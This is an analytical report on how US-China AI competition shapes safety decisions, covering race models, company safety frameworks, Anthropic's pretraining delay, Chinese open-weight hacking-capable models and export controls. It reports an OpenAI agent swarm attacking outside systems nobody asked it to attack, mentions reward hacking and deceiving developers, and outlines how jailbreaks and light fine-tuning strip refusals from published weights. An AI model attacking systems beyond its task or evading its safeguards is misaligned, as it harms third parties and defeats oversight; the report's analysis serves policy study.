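Security against theft is another kind of safety that can help a company compete. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Suppose a company leads by 0.4, thieves would take half of that lead, and good security uses up 0.05 of it. With security, the company keeps a lead of 0.35 instead of 0.2, which under full enmity allows a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.2. Defences against distillation protect a lead in the same way. Fear of China may therefore increase spending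 on security while reducing spending on work that doesn't protect the lead, such as checking whether a model has learned to deceive its developers.

Racing can reduce safety even when safety work costs nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster progress leaves researchers less time to study models at each level of ability. Even if every company kept its safety team fully staffed, the team would know less about each new model when it arrived.

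### Whether there is one winner and one source of danger

In most of these models, the first to finish wins a prize that the others can't share. A commentary in Lawfare agrees with Graylin that AI competition has no finish line, and adds that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first company. If that is right, losing is less bad, so e is small and even a narrow lead leaves room for a lot of safety work. The objection therefore doesn't refute the models. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that belief matters too. Companies and governments that think the winner takes everything will behave as though e were close to 1.

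Competition doesn't always make companies hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a company may delay a release to learn from its rivals' releases. They still expect companies to release too early when being first brings a large advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits hacking badly, because a model that comes second can still do harm, especially once its developer has published the weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the loser's precautions matter too, and the danger increased. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. With full enmity and no information about capabilities, a state that wasn't already taking every precaution takes half as many when the winner and loser contribute equally to the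 risk as when only the winner does.

The harm from hacking also falls unevenly, unlike the shared disaster in the models. If criminals use a Chinese model to rob South Korean banks, the banks and their customers lose money, but the developer doesn't. A company therefore has even less reason to prevent such harm than a disaster that would destroy it too, unless laws or customers make it pay. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls on the developer that skips precautions, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful.

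### Whether the leader will use its lead for safety

Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much extra effort improves the chance of winning. The pressure is strong when rivals are level and disappears when one is so far ahead that extra effort makes no difference. A large lead therefore removes one reason to spend less on safety, but a company may still do so because it can earn more from a better model or because it thinks the danger is small.

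In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only reason to go faster is to win, so a leader that is sure of winning spends its whole surplus on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow with its capability even when it is already ahead, so the leader may go some distance past the level of capability that safety research can handle before it pauses. If the risk of disaster is low enough, neither firm ever pauses.

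Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 people playing in pairs behaved in such a race. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

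The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. In analyses they hadn't planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

A lead made players more careful only in some situations. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, a larger lead did not make that player less likely to choose Unsafe again. The game differs from real AI development because players endangered only themselves, but its results give little support to the assumption that a leader will automatically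 use its advantage for safety.

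## How competition has affected safety decisions in the United States

American companies and officials often cite China to explain their decisions about AI safety. To judge whether the rivalry changed a decision, we need to know what someone decided, what reason they stated, what they gave up, and what they would probably have done without a Chinese rival. The last is the hardest to establish because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another if China had no AI industry, and each is usually closer to the other two than to any Chinese company.

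A stated reason for a decision is weak evidence by itself. A company that dislikes a rule may mention China because the argument persuades policymakers in Washington, and a company that is late with a product may call the delay a precaution. A decision is stronger evidence when whoever makes it loses money, customers or time as a result.

The effect of competition also depends on the kind of safety work. Security keeps rivals and criminals from stealing a model, misuse prevention stops customers from using it to do harm, and alignment means making the model do what people intend. The race models suggest that fear of China gives a company more reason to spend on security than on alignment.

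### Clauses that allow weaker standards

The large American developers publish safety frameworks, in which they list the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will put in place before using or releasing a model with those abilities. Some also explain what happens if a rival is less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements for dangerous abilities if another developer releases a model with those abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

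Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included an exception for competition since its first version in September 2023. That version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was near. The October 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company promised that if it loosened its rules in such a case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

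In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its safety policy's central promise to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors rushed ahead. This is the clearest case of an American company weakening a safety commitment and giving competition as the reason. But Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so it would probably have made the same change without China.

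The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit when applied to hacking. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3 and use it to write exploits, a closed model that refuses the same request protects fewer people. But the argument only covers abilities the weaker model already has, so if Chinese models are four months behind, it doesn't justify removing safeguards from the abilities American companies have added in the past four months.

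Anthropic doesn't seem to have used GLM-5.3 as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. Z.ai published the model's weights in August, and in November Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards against hacking.

### China as an argument against rules

The federal government has cited the race as a reason for weaker rules more openly than the companies have. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order stated that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, and given it the mission of ensuring American dominance in standards.

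In these cases the government cited the rivalry as a reason, but it also had other reasons. The administration favoured light regulation in many industries where China was not the main concern, and technology companies had their own objections to state laws. Sacks's posts on Kimi K3 showed that he recommended light rules whatever the size of the gap. Without China, the administration would have lacked its best argument for these policies but might well have adopted them anyway.

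The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed his call, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance Despite Warnings* (2026).

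A week later, on 19 September, Trump announced that he was forming an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term and led by an AI "czar". He wrote that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", as quoted in Ma's *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (2026). He also called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*.

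The announcement is good evidence that the president rejected a slowdown, but weaker evidence that he did so because of China. *Trump announces 'AI Force' as safety concerns and China rivalry mount* (Hess, 2026) links the announcement to the rivalry with China in its headline. But if the president thinks the danger is a hoax, he has no reason to slow down, whatever China does.

Ten days after that post, Trump had six companies sign a one-page safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a decision to let the industry regulate itself after an alarming series of safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump,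 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, but Amodei called it only "a start".

Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, this is the kind of neglect that race models predict. But it would be an effect of the rivalry with China only if the executives dismissed the warnings for fear of China. They may instead have feared Anthropic or Google, or had reasons unrelated to competition.

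### Federal control over releases

While Trump was promising not to hinder AI companies, his administration was already slowing the release of their best products. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, and it approved access one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

By July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest frontier models, according to CNBC sources cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the users themselves through their programmes for defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The report appeared on the day Sacks attacked the idea of federal approval before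 release.

The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, meaning that companies behaved as if they needed permission although no law required it. He noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies also wanted to join a "trusted partner" programme that gives members early access to the most advanced models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that it was largely unclear how the programme worked.

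American companies earn less from a model that only selected customers can use, so these controls are strong evidence that the race doesn't always push safety aside. The government accepted slower releases from American companies in the same summer that Kimi K3 made China look closer than ever.

It is less clear how much of this effort was a response to China. The stated concern was security, and restricting a model's release protects American networks from criminals as well as from Chinese spies. It also hinders distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another. Officials might therefore support the same controls whether they cared only about safety or only about staying ahead.

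The controls also deal mainly with misuse. A customer whitelist keeps a hacking tool away from thieves, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's swarm did when it attacked Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work can look for that kind of failure. In September Anthropic committed to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", so that evaluators could check its training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

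In October Anthropic gave this access to six METR employees. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The order of events fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top," in which companies can compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This kind of competition depends on companies competing for the same recruits and customers, so it works much better between two companies in San Francisco than between one there and one in Beijing.

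OpenAI had other reasons to accept outside evaluators, though. Its agents had attacked another company, and the White House accord had just endorsed outside evaluation. Many of its employees may also have wanted a slower pace. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter in which employees of several leading companies asked for the ability to slow development. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. Accidents and pressure from staff probably explain more of the increase in safety work that autumn than competition with China does.

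### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is the most direct test so far of whether a leading company will give up time for safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

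Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

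The company also moved staff to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had gone to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. They came from the teams that build and run the models, and could otherwise have worked on more capable models.

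Anthropic had joined the stock market earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement of the delay. One morning's price is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But the rise makes it harder to argue that shareholders force companies to neglect safety.

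In his essay, Amodei cites China mainly as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls, and he applauds the White House for moving towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Amodei backs three bills aimed at restraining China in other ways and that he thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

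Amodei also put figures on that advantage, writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week pause is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. If "a few months" means three, it is almost half of a lead over another American company. By these figures, Anthropic has more reason to hurry because of OpenAI and Google than because of any Chinese developer.

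A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic could delay because of the American lead over China. The commenter thought that American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese companies had started to fall behind, so Anthropic could relax. Reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot appeared in the same month, which fits this explanation. If correct, it would be an example of a lead benefiting safety, but the commenter was guessing, and Anthropic did not give this reason.

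Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use its chips for post-training over the winter anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement. The evaluators inside the company are much better placed to check, since part of their job is to verify that Anthropic keeps such commitments.

### How much time the measures gain

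Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median estimate of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run, and its staff can keep improving methods and existing models while they wait.

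The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or ASI. Two members of the project have also proposed a much stricter measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), under which companies would move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. The table compares the estimates.

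| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
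| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These figures all come from the same group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model describes a future period, and its results depend on guesses about how quickly AI will improve itself.

Anthropic's proposed 14-day waits would each slow research by less than 14 days, because researchers could go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, as the critic Olle Häggström assumes it might be, six waits would delay it by less than 12 weeks in total. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

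These estimates make it less likely that Anthropic gave up much by waiting. A delay of two or three days is about 2% of a four-month lead over China. If the estimate is right, Anthropic could delay without putting the American lead at risk, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a delay of months.

However, the estimates leave out some of the benefits. Six weeks of security work may be worth more before a model is trained than afterwards, because there are no weights to steal yet. The transferred staff may also make discoveries that matter long after January. A measure can therefore improve safety considerably while hardly slowing AI down.

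Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting periods would gain far less than a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an agreement with Beijing. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

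People who hold either view think the lead over China is too short for the safety work they would like. The strictest measure in the table would use up an entire four-to-eight-month lead if China kept its present pace. China might slow down too, since part of its progress depends on copying American models, but nobody knows by how much.

### Staff, computing power and public money

Announcements about individual projects don't show whether a company spends a growing or shrinking share of its resources on safety. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people would be a much larger shift in a research staff of 500 than in one of 5,000. The teams that build models may also have grown by more than 100 in the same period.

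Promises of computing power for safety work also need checking. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had no close Chinese competitor at the time, so competition with China is an unlikely explanation.

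Larsen and Dean want companies to publish regular accounts of how they use their chips and have an independent auditor verify them. In their made-up example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to develop more capable models and 4% for other research, such as safety. With real figures, outsiders could see whether the safety share falls after a strong Chinese release. To tell whether Chinese or American competition was responsible, they would also need to look at the share after a strong American release.

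The US government has spent little on AI testing by the industry's standards. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Two years later, Anthropic promised the participants in Project Glasswing $100 million in usage credits, although credits cost a company less to provide than their list price.

The rivalry may nevertheless have helped the institute survive under an administration that disliked its original name. Evaluating Chinese models gave it a new purpose and requires much the same skills as testing American ones. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for instance, covered refusals as well as hacking.

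## How competition has affected safety decisions in China

Chinese developers took few visible precautions against the use of their models for hacking until the models became good at it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights at launch in June 2026, and when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it promised to publish the weights within 11 days. In August and October, the same two companies announced they had delayed or weakened a model because of its hacking ability. As with Anthropic's delay, these decisions are better evidence of concern about safety if the companies lost something by making them.

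### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

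Z.ai first gave the model to a group of launch partners. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also started OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

The company also published its tally of 2,436 flaws in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old, and *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that some were in Windows, Android and macOS. The tally counts flaws found, not flaws fixed, so it doesn't show how much safer the software became before the company released the model's weights.

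Z.ai put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. That gave defenders very little time, because maintainers need about two weeks to repair a serious flaw, by Anthropic's figures, and users then have to install the update.

The delay also did Z.ai little harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the prices Z.ai was charging for access to GLM-5.3 while the weights were unpublished and customers couldn't get the model from a cheaper host. In the meantime, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

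Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It can enforce that limit on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can use all of the model's abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict their strongest hacking models for as long as they like, whereas Z.ai gave up most of its control after 14 days.

### How the safeguards performed in outside tests

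SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

According to CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. But its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and they allowed it to help develop exploits.

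UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network. Their results don't show how often American models would have refused, because those models ran without their filters.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's tasks either, although the institute used it through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot could have blocked hacking requests there, as American companies do, so publishing the model's weights doesn't explain the lack of refusals.

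GLM-5.3 is the best test of whether Z.ai's two weeks helped, because the company had trained it to refuse. Anthropic's researchers usually got past its safeguards with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the model also refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. The new safeguards apparently stopped little even when nobody had tampered with them.

Some American models are also easy to trick. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that get past a model's refusals on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

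### Removing safeguards and removing knowledge

Published weights come without the developer's filters and account checks, but they include the model's trained refusals. Developers usually add these refusals late in training, without removing the abilities the model already has. An attacker can therefore weaken the refusals and keep the abilities by training the model a little further, at low cost, on examples in which it complies.

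Filtering the training data is harder to undo. If a model never learned a technique, an attacker has no hidden ability to unlock and must train the model on it, which takes suitable data, computing power and skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts relevant to biological weapons before training small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, but they could use the information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

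Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. A programming assistant has to understand memory, networks and other people's code, and an attacker needs the same knowledge. Descriptions of vulnerabilities are also easy to find online, and an agent can read them while it works.

### Moonshot's filtering

Moonshot noticed that its model's hacking ability rose steadily during post-training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises used to train the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

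It then compared the model with a version trained without the filtering. In this internal test, a model receives a program such as the Linux kernel, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must use the flaw to run code of its choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered one solved 81.0%.

If filtering only made the model less reliable, an attacker could make up this difference with a few more attempts. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard and each attempt is independent. The filtered model's success rate per attempt would then be about 43%, down from 54%, and with five attempts instead of three it would solve about 94% of the tasks. If filtering instead made the model unable to do some tasks, extra attempts wouldn't help with those. Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't tell which is closer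 to the truth.

The filtering also came late, because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and the new model kept whatever that base had already learned about security. Even after filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3 on the internal test, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot still deserves credit for measuring the effect and publishing a modest result. Its sacrifice is easier to see than Z.ai's, since it knowingly released a model that was worse at something customers might pay for. UK AISI later found that the filtered model matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which shows that it was still dangerous. The filtering didn't necessarily fail, though, because the unfiltered version might have done better.

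The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, a company that stays a few months behind the Americans never has to withhold its weights. The standard also assumes that a closed model with filters gives the public the same abilities as downloadable weights.

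Moonshot's principle resembles the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's release. Each company could cite a release from the other's country, OpenAI to justify relaxing its rules and Moonshot to justify publishing more. The conditions in OpenAI's clause should limit such a cycle, but Moonshot's only stated condition is that it stays behind.

### What Beijing could do with a dangerous model

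ChinaTalk's writers described three ways the Chinese government might respond to a domestic model as good at hacking as Mythos.

It could let the company publish the weights. Foreign businesses would then adopt Chinese technology, but criminals could use the model against China too.

The Chinese government could give ministries and trusted companies access to an AI model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. They would have time to repair their systems, while the Ministry of State Security could look for flaws to use abroad. The paper suggests officials might keep postponing a wider release because none of them would want the blame if something went wrong.

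The government could instead keep the model secret and release only a weaker version to the public. It would need a small, close-knit group of AI researchers to cooperate, many of whom have worked overseas.

In July 2026, four of the writers, who sign with their first names, estimated how likely each outcome was:

| Writer | Open release | Trusted users first | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
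| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan argued that the benefits of openness, such as a better image abroad, are spread thinly, while the harms fall on a security state that doesn't want to share hacking tools. Aqib gave more weight to the fact that the government had recently let Moonshot launch Kimi K3 without any obvious scrutiny. Lily noted that most of the experts who could brief officials on the danger have a stake in the AI industry. Irene pointed to China's history of secret projects, including its nuclear weapons programme, and thought a model would be easier to hide than a factory.

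GLM-5.3's release combined the first two outcomes. Selected partners got the model only two weeks before its wider release, and Z.ai presented the arrangement as its own decision. According to Aqib, developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, so officials may have influenced the decision.

### From the July reports to the October rules

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Future models might be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use", according to the Reuters report as quoted by ChinaTalk.

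The rules that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October are much milder. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies can't export at all or can export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list.

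Officials distinguish between letting foreigners use a model and handing over the technology, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. The table, based on a Xinhua report, shows how the draft would treat a restricted model.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the company's service | No export licence needed |
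| By downloading weights published before the rules | Exempt |
| By downloading weights published later | Automatic licence |
| Through the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on their own servers | Ordinary licence |

Open publication spreads hacking ability most widely, yet it needs only an automatic licence. If Beijing's main aim were to keep such abilities from criminals, we would expect stricter control of open publication. The draft bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Those entries clearly cover specialised tools, but it is less clear whether they cover a general model that can also hack.

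China's export controls restrict a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The first two thresholds are poor measures of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion parameters but came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Training a model of its kind on 30 trillion tokens takes about a fourteenth of the computing threshold. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but was much worse at writing exploits.

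Registration seems quick. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. On the ministry's form, companies mainly state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The announcement doesn't mention hacking tests. In November, the new rules didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that has done best on UK AISI's ranges.

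Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also emphasises the automatic licences for open publication. These licences suggest that supporters of openness won most of the argument, at least for now. But the government has created a system it could tighten by requiring ordinary licences instead, whereas in July it had no comparable control over weights.

### Why companies and officials acted

Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep their models open. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to the restricted Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. American restrictions thus gave Z.ai a way to win customers. This is one way competition can weaken safety, since a company that is behind can gain by offering what the leader withholds.

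Commercial interests can also favour restriction. KIberblick points out that Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence on Moonshot's weights as restrictive. Such licences protect sales but don't stop a thief from using the models. Jordan expects the leading Chinese companies to close more of their models because they need income to pay for research. That would make the models easier to control, even if safety wasn't the reason for closing them.

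Fear of attacks at home matters more to the government. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that AI tools for making malicious software could be used against China's own infrastructure, defence industry and government systems. Aqib thinks state-owned companies might be the first victims because their security is notoriously poor. Developers, in turn, fear a crackdown if they publish a dangerous model too hastily.

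But officials also want to keep valuable technology in China. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), one expert calls the AI entries a measure against proliferation, while another says the list stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. The draft list's entries on malicious software fit the first explanation, but it also covers solar panels and medicines, which fits the second better.

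Reputation probably mattered to both companies, because they want foreign customers and American officials were already calling Chinese models dangerous. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can point to a delay and a published test when it answers such warnings.

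The best explanation for the form of Z.ai's precautions is that the company copied its American rivals. It chose launch partners, promised to widen access responsibly and announced a programme for verified users, all of which Anthropic or OpenAI had done first. Wagner called the approach a kind of "Project Glasswing" with Chinese characteristics. Without the American example, Z.ai might still have worried about the model, but it would have been less likely to respond this way. The rivalry therefore seems to have spread a safety practice to China, though in a much weaker form.

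### Safety research and spending

No reliable public figure exists for how much Chinese companies or the Chinese government spend on AI safety research, so nobody can say whether competition has raised or lowered that spending. The available evidence concerns promises and individual projects.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that covered testing for dangerous abilities. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

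Chinese labs do some safety research. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, including hacking. While training GLM-5.3, Z.ai studied and tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. Such work can improve alignment, but it also makes the model a better programming assistant, so Z.ai would have reason to fund it even if it cared only about sales.

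Government priorities may direct safety spending toward censorship. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told reporters that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A company that hires people to keep a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party can count their salaries as spending on AI safety. To compare safety spending in China and the United States, researchers would need separate figures for censorship, misuse prevention, security and alignment.
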